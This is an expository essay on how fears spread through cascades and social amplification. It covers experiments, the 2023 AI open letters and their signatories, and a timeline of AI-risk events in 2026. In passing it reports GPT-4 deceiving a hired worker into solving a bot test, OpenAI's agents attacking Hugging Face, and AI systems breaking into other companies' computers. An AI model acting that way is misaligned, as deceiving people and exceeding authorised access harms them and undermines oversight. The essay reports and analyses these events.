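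In the 1992 model, Carla, on the street with the soil kits, follows her two neighbors despite her own clean test, on odds of only 1.3 to 1. The average laboratory participant in her place would stay, and Dev would then learn something from her choice. Real cascades should therefore begin later than the model predicts and rest on more evidence, as long as people have some evidence of their own. Participants in these experiments always have their own evidence and know exactly how reliable it is. Someone who hears that a chemical in apple juice causes cancer usually has neither advantage, and may follow others much more readily.

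Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that paid people for giving the same report as others, to model settings in which people have a reason to conform. They observed substantial cascades. Money is a crude substitute for approval, but this is about as close as the urn experiments have come to a reputational cascade. A participant who is paid to agree may announce an urn she considers unlikely, so her announcement may not reflect what she believes.

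Choices alone cannot distinguish a cascade from a herd, in which everyone has chosen alike but strong enough evidence would still make someone break away. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices, which made it possible to tell the two apart.

### Warnings that people pass along

Unlike a guess about an urn, a warning changes as people retell it. Kasperson and colleagues described this in 1988 as the amplification of risk, but for a long time few researchers measured it.

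Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used a version of the game of telephone to study how information about a risk spreads from person to person. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then talked freely about it with a second person, who talked with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers ran 15 chains and identified 61 separate pieces of information in the conversations.

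Most of the facts disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new claims, two of which survived to the end. Messages in different chains also became less alike. At the first position, on average 53 percent of what one chain's message contained was missing from another's, and by the tenth, 87 percent was missing.

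The tone of the message lasted better than its content. Favorable statements about triclosan dropped out faster than unfavorable ones, so the share of unfavorable statements grew. People who considered triclosan risky tended to leave out the reassuring parts, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The link between a person's opinion and these changes was modest, with a correlation of 0.25.

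Listeners moved on average about 45 percent of the way from their earlier opinion toward the tone of what they heard. For example, a woman who rates the danger at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, then hears a message in which 80 percent of the judgments are unfavorable, would move to about 0.58. She would then pass on a somewhat more alarming message than she would have before hearing it. This feedback loop is central to Kuran and Sunstein's theory.

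Moussaïd and colleagues simulated these two habits on a computer, with listeners moving toward the message and speakers bending it toward their own view. In many runs, mild leanings grew more extreme with each retelling. Even a neutral message among neutral people could end up strongly favorable or strongly unfavorable, depending on chance changes early on. But when a neutral message entered a population that was already very worried, it soon became alarming while people's opinions ended where they had started, so the retelling revealed existing fear rather than creating it. The participants in the experiment also leaned toward worry at the outset, with an average of about 0.65 in the simulation that matched them, so at least some of the growing alarm in their conversations probably reflected what they already thought.

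Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether giving people the facts again would correct the drift. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, to pass messages along 14 chains online. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven discussed food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that contained 21 favorable and 21 unfavorable statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The next person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the next person in the other also received the four original articles. Each branch then continued through two more people.

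Messages became more negative along the chain, and this rise was statistically significant for nuclear energy but not for food additives. Jagiello and Hills concluded that messages about dreaded topics become negative faster, but when they tested whether the two patterns differed, they found no significant difference. Their data support the weaker claim that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, with 74 percent of statements unfavorable, compared with 65 percent for food additives.

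At the sixth position, people who had read the articles distorted 20 percent of the statements, compared with 61 percent for those who had not, and added many more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still significantly more negative than those of the first readers, who had seen the same articles without another person's negative summary. Their messages were also not significantly less negative than those of people who had received no articles, though with seven chains in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

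In a University of Warwick press release (2018), Hills said that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction." The experiment supports this for the mood of the messages, at least on nuclear energy, but their accuracy improved a good deal. A health department that publishes balanced facts during a scare might find that people repeat the facts correctly but remain just as worried.

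People who said they knew more about the topic changed their opinions less and wrote less negative messages. This supports Kuran and Sunstein's view that cascades depend on a poorly informed public, although participants rated their own knowledge and the experimenters did not try to increase it. Participants' average rating of the danger rose by 0.13 during the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase may have come from being made to think about the topic, because the experiment had no comparison group that wrote about it without reading anything.

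In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) put some of their 146 participants under stress before they read about triclosan and told another person about it. The stressed participants became less concerned about triclosan than the others did. Their stress came from an unrelated task, not from fear of triclosan, so this doesn't show that frightened crowds calm down. But it is a reason to doubt that a tense public mood by itself makes every warning more powerful.

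In all these chains, each person hears from only one other person and sometimes reads some articles. Participants therefore can't be swayed by how many people are worried, and they don't risk a majority's disapproval by disagreeing. The experiments show how talk can shift a warning's tone, but not how pressure from many worried people makes a cascade grow.

### Saying what one thinks

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested how people respond to pressure from a group. Asch seated each student among several people who seemed to be fellow participants but were following his instructions. Everyone in turn said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in a little more than a third of those rounds, although about a quarter of the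 students never did.

When Asch interviewed the students afterward, some said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. More said they had decided that the group must be right and their own eyesight was at fault. The same wrong answer could thus come from a wish to fit in or from a sincere inference. These correspond to the reputational and informational processes that Kuran and Sunstein later combined. Students also conformed far less when they could write their answers privately, or when one other person gave the right answer. A single open skeptic may therefore have a large effect on people who share his doubts.

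Asch's helpers gave their wrong answers regardless of what the student said, so a student who gave in influenced nobody. The subject, the lengths of lines, was also harmless. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied an opinion that many Americans are reluctant to express. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people around Pittsburgh and offered each a dollar to authorize a donation, at no cost to themselves, to a group that wants to reduce immigration sharply. To make the group's views plain, the researchers quoted its founder, who wanted the country to keep a "European-American majority".

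Half of the participants first read that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half read that Donald Trump had won its metropolitan area. Both statements were true. The researchers also promised half of the participants that their decisions would stay anonymous, and led the other half to think that people in their area might see their names and decisions online. The table gives the share who authorized the donation.

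| What participants had read | Anonymous decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Among people who had read about Clinton's victory, about a third of those who would have donated anonymously held back in public. Reading about Trump's victory removed this gap between public and anonymous donations and left anonymous donations unchanged. It also raised participants' average estimate of the share of local voters who held anti-immigrant views from 43 to 50 percent. People became more willing to act on an opinion where others could see it, without becoming more hostile to immigrants. Under the hidden-belief reading, the same thing happens in a surge, and the researchers could check for it because they had measured what people did in private.

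Some people probably authorized the donation for the dollar, so 30 percent is not an estimate of how many held such views. The experiment also cannot show whether news of Trump's victory freed people to speak or news of Clinton's victory silenced them. An earlier experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, run in the weeks around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory freed people to speak. People who had received no news of his growing popularity donated less when they expected a researcher to see their decision, and his victory removed this difference.

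A second experiment examined how people interpret what others do in public. The researchers gave 1,830 Democrats two dollars each to divide with someone who had made the donation. The participants gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than to those who had donated in private or where Clinton won. They apparently reasoned that the donor might have been trying to please the neighbors. Kuran and Sunstein thought people make too little allowance for social pressure. These participants did allow for it, but the researchers had told them who won the area and that the donation was public. Someone who hears a neighbor call a dump dangerous isn't given that kind of information about the pressure the neighbor may be under.

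### Warnings about AI

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction from AI distract from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and faked images. In the theory's terms, one alarm would make other dangers less available. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

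Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject differed. Participants then rated various risks. The table shows how much higher or lower people who read about extinction rated each risk than the control group did. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons.

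| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only significant effect on concern about present harms was an increase. The best evidence for the critics is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. Hoes said only that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones, in the University of Zurich's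 *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI systems as if they were people, notes that people can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can legislate on both. It accepts the experimental result as evidence against the idea that one worry distracts individuals from another, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. Similarly, the question after Flight 800 was what officials worked on first, which experiments on newspaper readers cannot answer.

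Researchers disagree about whether talk of extinction can rouse people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. Their message tests supported the view that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation and start from the premise that governing AI well requires public engagement, so they were looking for messages that engage people. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a reader can rate catastrophe as slightly more likely and still do nothing about it.

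Another experiment suggests that the slant of press coverage has a sizable effect. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports a study in which about 490 people saw coverage stressing either the risks or the benefits of using generative AI for health advice, then answered questions about that use. The difference in coverage accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors did not explain. It had a larger effect than whether the system was a specialized medical one or whether it performed better than people had expected. Because no group saw neutral coverage, the risk stories may have frightened people, the benefit stories may have reassured them, or both.

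This seems to conflict with Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann's studies, in which the media played a negligible role. But the students in those studies had years of experience to draw on when they judged familiar causes of death, whereas few people know anyone whom an AI system has harmed with bad medical advice. Newspapers probably have the most influence on new risks, which include most of the dangers people associate with AI. According to the review of anthropomorphism, stories about machines with minds and intentions may make speculative dangers easy to picture and so more available, but researchers have yet to establish whether this causes fear.

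In the experiments on headlines and health advice, each participant read the material and answered questions without hearing from other participants. The results therefore concern the first step of a possible cascade, when a warning reaches somebody, and provide little evidence about whether that person would frighten anyone else. To test whether a cascade explains concern about AI, researchers would have to repeat the triclosan chains with warnings about AI, starting with people whose private opinions they had already recorded.

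### From a first alarm to a new law

No experiment has followed a cascade from the event that triggers it to the regulation that results. The experiment that comes closest to showing a complete feedback loop is about pop music. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular in these worlds than among people who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck mattered a great deal for the others.

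This supports Kuran and Sunstein's claim that the same facts can lead to different collective outcomes. But nobody in the experiment had a reason to pretend to like a song, and a mistaken choice had no consequences. A comparable experiment on fear would need several separate communities that receive the same ambiguous warning, with a penalty for dissent in some of them and regular anonymous measurements of what people believe. It could test the step that is specific to the theory, in which one person feigns alarm and another sincerely believes him. No experiment described here has tested that step, because each measures either what people infer from others or what they are willing to say in front of them.

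The gap has practical causes. Researchers cannot ethically convince a town that its water is poisonous, and a scare such as Love Canal takes years. Availability entrepreneurs also choose their moment and their audience, while experimenters assign people at random to remove that kind of choice.

At least one field experiment has tested the last step, from public opinion to law. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico on a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. But the vote was about spending rather than a risk, and the legislators were responding to a survey of ordinary voters, whereas officials at Love Canal were responding to the residents who turned up. No similar experiment has tested how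 far a legislature would follow people whose public alarm was greater than their private concern.

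## The 2023 open letters on AI, their signatories and their critics

In the spring of 2023, thousands of researchers and executives signed open letters about AI, and critics soon called the result a panic. Researchers cannot stage a public scare about AI, but they can study what people said during a real surge of concern. A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a text on a certain day. It is more informative if the signer's earlier views are on record, or if signing put a job or money at risk.

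### Smoke in the room

Six years earlier, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that group pressure was holding back concern about future AI systems that would match people at almost any intellectual task. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke even when it made them cough.

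Yudkowsky's explanation was that the students were afraid of looking panicky, so they all tried to look calm while checking on the others. He thought a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly because it makes it socially acceptable to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

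Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never provide such a moment, because people could always explain away an impressive result. Some leading researchers had written that they would take the prospect seriously once they could see how to build such a system with current tools, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once a system seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought none of this would happen until the system had practically arrived.

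He also doubted that experts who confidently called such systems distant had thought much about it. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that no program would reach 80 percent on a certain language test, when the best score was between 50 and 60. Within months, a new method scored about 70. The story suggests that the panelists knew less about the future than they had implied, but it does not show that any of them was privately worried.

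Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI progress, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that people hide their fear to avoid embarrassment, but doubted that an alarm stops them from doing so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspected that alarms work mostly by waking people up, by making an unbearable noise, or because somebody in authority will be angry with those who stay.

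Grace also noted that Latané and Darley favored a slightly different explanation, in which people who see others relaxing fail to recognize the danger. Yudkowsky took the students to be hiding their fear, which is a kind of falsification, while the psychologists thought they were sincerely reassured, as in an informational cascade. The students' behavior in the smoky room fits both explanations, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that AI researchers were secretly afraid.

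Grace thought concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people accept the embarrassment of speaking early. In her view, concern about the ozone layer and genetic engineering had grown this way, without any single event that convinced everyone. Her account resembles Granovetter's model of riots, in which people with low thresholds for joining make it easier for the next to join. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that the rarity of alarms is bad news, because it means that for most dangers, nothing lets everyone know that everyone else has noticed.

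Grace also pointed out that if shame suppresses fear of AI, it suppresses fear of spiders, soil loss, and politicians who drink children's blood too. The idea therefore gives no reason to think that AI in particular is dangerous. To Grace, an eminent person vouching for the danger, such as Stephen Hawking, seemed closer to a fire alarm for AI than any technical achievement.

### Eleven weeks in 2023

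OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22. The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. It warned of propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and machines that might eventually outnumber and replace people.

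The letter's timing fits the view that new evidence drove concern, since GPT-4 had given many people something new to react to at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out machines. But the signatories did not respond independently. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, then asked people to sign it before publication. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced his signature on March 29 in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023).

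The press quickly covered the letter, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *FLI open letter*, listed reports by the New York Times, the BBC, CNN, Time and several others. The institute also pointed out that in the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. It presented this as a sign of momentum beyond its own efforts, but the center's president had signed the letter.

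On May 1 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he believed had behaved responsibly. He was also 75 and ready to retire.

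In 2015 Hinton told the New Yorker that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070 and that he was not hopeful about the result, because governments would use it to terrorize people. So he had not been hiding a fear of AI. He later shortened his estimate of how soon it would come, and he attributed the change to what the new systems could do. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he too had shortened his estimate, from decades or even centuries to two decades at most and possibly a few years. These are the clearest cases of belief following evidence, although the two men have worked together for decades, so their views are not independent.

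The third event came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree with it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI.

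A short preface said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many of them were concerned. Yudkowsky had said that a fire alarm works by creating this kind of common knowledge. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that people in the field wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were worried, when many expressed concern in private.

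His claim is the purest version of the hidden-belief reading, but he was promoting the statement and gave no count of private opinions. The claim also fits the most famous signatories poorly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts had signed an open letter about AI's possible pitfalls in January 2015. If the statement revealed hidden concern, it did so mainly among researchers little known outside the field.

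### What the signatories of the pause letter believed

It is uncertain how many people signed the pause letter. The trade publication Computing counted 1,125 names when the news broke (*1000 researchers, CEOs*). *Why They're Worried*, by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a figure of over 50,000 within two months of publication, but the letter's own page now shows 31,810. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, admitted that somebody had maliciously added people who had not signed, so removing unverified names may explain part of the gap.

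To find out why the first signatories had signed, Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, mostly to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Their study was a course paper without peer review, and the quarter who responded may not represent the rest. But they let interviewees check how the paper represented them, and it is the best record of the signatories' reasons.

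Almost none of the signatories who were asked about the letter had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought that the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

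The signatories signed because they thought companies were releasing AI systems too fast and a public letter would make people notice. Most mentioned job losses. Others worried about false information, lonely people's attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few companies. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training method called reinforcement learning, complained that civil engineers would never test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. The software researcher James Koppel went further, arguing that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

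Vardi's signature comes close to knowledge falsification as Kuran and Sunstein define it, since he endorsed statements he did not believe, though apparently not to avoid disapproval. He told the students that the letter was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. But a newspaper reader who counted him as one more expert afraid that machines would replace humanity would have overestimated how many experts feared that, just as D overestimated the alarm at Love Canal because C was pretending.

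The list also left out people who were worried, such as Hinton, who did not sign while he worked for Google. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of expert fear, which it could overstate or understate. It is better evidence that many experts disliked the pace of development, as did every signatory the students heard from.

The interviews give some clues about imitation. The first signatories agreed to sign before the letter was public, so they could not have been following people who signed later. They could still see other names, however. Baeza-Yates said that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of making an impact. For him the names made signing more useful, a motive that neither the informational nor the reputational model describes. People who signed after the letter made headlines may have had different reasons, but the students did not study this group.

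It is harder to tell from the interviews when people became worried. Chuck Anderson, who works on neural networks at Colorado State University, had been concerned for years about poorly reviewed research and misleading press coverage. Alessandro Perilli, who had led a large automation project at the software company Red Hat, said he felt for the first time that technology seriously threatened jobs. Anderson's concern sounds like a long-standing belief, and Perilli's sounds like a response to evidence. The written questionnaire had no questions about what people had thought before GPT-4 or whether they had been afraid to speak.

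The Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern" among the public, researchers, business leaders and policymakers. The interviews support this claim where the concern was about the speed of development, but they give little support to the idea that most early signatories had secretly feared extinction. The institute conceded that not all of them agreed completely with the letter.

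### What it cost to speak

Some people had good reason to keep quiet. Hinton told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. But The Decoder, a German news site, reported that three researchers from DeepMind, Google's sister company, were among the letter's first signatories.

Better evidence that speaking out could cost AI company employees money emerged in May 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

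Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his shares, though he could not have known he would when he refused.

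In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop penalizing risk-related criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow, because these mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

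The anonymous signatures suggest that employees were afraid of the consequences, although outsiders cannot tell whether the fear was justified. One named signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his own company and signed to support the principle. As with the pause letter, signing did not necessarily mean believing that something terrible was happening.

OpenAI's terms penalized criticizing the company, not expressing fear of AI in general. An employee who called OpenAI careless could lose a fortune, while Altman could sign a statement about extinction without risking his position. Some critics thought signing helped him, because it made his product sound powerful and him sound responsible. The public record from before May 2024 therefore probably understates how critical insiders were of their employers. It is a better guide to what executives were willing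 to say about the distant future.

Someone who expects to lose most of his savings by speaking out is unlikely to be pretending, so his case is a poor example of a reputational cascade. But he may still be mistaken, and he may have formed his views among colleagues who all shared them. Resigning on principle also earns respect in circles of people who worry about AI.

After OpenAI released its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, some spoke up, and most said nothing in public. If hundreds had been eager to denounce the company, more would probably have done so. But they still had to keep its secrets, and many still owned shares whose value depended on its success, so their silence is only modest evidence that most were content.

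### The charge of panic

In a 2013 law review article on what he called technopanics, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that new media and technologies regularly provoke intense fear that later looks excessive. He attributed this to older people's nostalgia, journalists' knowledge that bad news sells, and interest groups and officials who inflate threats for their own purposes. He thought that people usually learn to live with a new technology by trial and error, and that laws written in fear prevent them from doing so. In 2023 he criticized proposals for worldwide control of AI, which he considered both unwise and unlikely to work.

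Thierer's history is a useful warning, but it has the same selection problem as Kuran and Sunstein's three scares. His case for trial and error also depends on being able to recover from the errors. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right." Thierer and Rosman could agree about every past panic and still differ on AI, because they disagree about whether its first serious failure would be survivable.

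In June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the fear of AI a moral panic. He argued that a program is mathematics and code, with no desires, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. He sorted the people calling for regulation into "Baptists," who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers," executives who want rules that will keep out competitors. The terms refer to the two groups that gained from Prohibition. He added that many professional critics of AI are paid to be pessimistic.

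Andreessen's argument about desires is the most substantial part of his essay, but it is not about how fear spreads. People who worry about extinction mostly do not claim that AI will hate anyone. In a passage that Struckman and Kupiec quote, the Future of Life Institute had written that the danger comes from AI's competence, "not from how it feels, but what it does." A system that pursues a badly chosen goal could do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. Whether future systems will pursue goals that way is a technical question.

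In *Are the Robots Taking Over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) connected films such as *I, Robot* with "mass hysteria around robot-induced doomsday" and cited the pause letter's almost 34,000 signatures as an illustration of this hysteria. They argued that poor education about what AI can and cannot do is one of the main causes of such fear. They also took bias and other present harms seriously. Two of them worked for Holistic AI, a company that helps businesses manage the risks of AI.

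Ignorance is a poor explanation for why people such as Barto and Bengio signed, since they helped invent the methods in question. It may better explain the public's concern, since many people know AI mainly from films and headlines. The paper also calls the risk low, citing a forecasting study that put experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent. If that estimate were right, the risk to each person would be more than a hundred times what the NRDC had estimated for a child exposed to Alar.

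Opposing views remained in public discussion in 2023, whereas Kuran and Sunstein expected a cascade to push them out. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, ridiculed the fear of extinction throughout the year. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors rejected the pause letter, which had cited their research in support, because they thought it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that people made just about every argument for and against the letter within weeks. Some people may still have kept their doubts to themselves, even though famous skeptics were easy to find.

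### Campaigners and their money

Critics also claimed that wealthy groups had manufactured the alarm. The Future of Life Institute had an endowment of more than $665 million in 2021, mainly from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who signed the center's statement. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding an organization that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network steered lawmakers toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms.

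Some signatories also had commercial interests. Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, had registered his own AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date, and the company later competed with OpenAI.

Both nonprofits fit Kuran and Sunstein's definition of an availability entrepreneur. They chose the timing, prepared the text, recruited well-known signatories and sought press coverage, much as the NRDC and its public relations firm had done in the Alar campaign. But availability entrepreneurs can be sincere. Moskovitz presumably funded work on AI risk because he was already worried about it, and grants do not explain why Hinton gave up his post at Google.

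The interviews suggest that campaigners shaped the surge in a narrower way, by making experts look more worried about catastrophe than they were without having to change anyone's mind. Most of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec were thinking about jobs, false information and careless engineering. They signed a letter from an institute devoted to preventing catastrophe because no other letter was about to reach so many people. Critics who cared most about present harms published their own replies, but these drew far less attention.

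Andreessen's earlier essay on availability cascades, which does not mention AI, undercuts the charge of panic as he and others later used it. He wrote that nobody can judge how important a topic is by "the presence, or size, or absence, of a cascade," because many important topics never set one off and many unimportant ones do. If that is right, the rush of signatures in 2023 is no evidence that AI is dangerous, and proof that people copied one another would be no evidence that it is safe. The quiet of earlier years would be equally uninformative, which is close to what Yudkowsky had argued from the smoke-filled room experiment. In his own 2023 essay, Andreessen conceded that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern.

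The same essay on cascades describes startup founders as availability entrepreneurs who try to make the public think about their product until everyone wants it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, enthusiasm for AI spread at least as fast as fear of it, and executives at competing companies had obvious reasons to copy one another. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver who signed the pause letter, hoped it would give those executives "some cover" for being cautious. He thought the companies had slowed somewhat but said it was impossible to know.

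## The AI incidents, resignations and calls to slow down in 2026

Concern about AI surged again in 2026, and this time much of it came from people who still worked for the companies building the technology. They had more to react to than the signatories of 2023, because AI systems had since broken into other companies' computers and were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. The table lists the year's main events and what each added to the public debate.

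| Date | Event | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 9–12 | Researchers leave Anthropic and OpenAI over their concerns; an essay on AI and jobs goes viral | Speakers, and a large audience for the essay |
| April 7 | Anthropic reveals that an unreleased model can find long-overlooked security flaws | A fact |
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide | A fact about its own work, and a company as speaker |
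| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face | A fact |
| July 28 | More than 1,200 AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Speakers |
| By early September | Investigators report that the attack was larger than OpenAI first said | Facts |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger supports him | Mostly a larger audience |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress, and rivals agree | A stronger demand from company heads |
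| October | David Robinson resigns from OpenAI | A speaker |
| November 5 | Evaluators estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed | A fact, with the main data withheld |
| November 30 | Anthropic says it is delaying the training of its next model | Little, since investors already knew |

### February to June

On February 9, Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company. He warned that "the world is in peril" and said he wanted to write poetry. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), a researcher left OpenAI in the same week over ethical concerns. Another OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote that he "finally" felt the existential threat from AI, which makes the fear sound new. Axios linked the warnings to evidence that new models could build complex products and then improve them without human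 help. It also reported that most people at these companies still expected to manage AI without serious harm.

The warning that spread most widely that week came from someone outside these companies, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer. He compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic and wrote mainly about what AI would do to people's jobs and lives.

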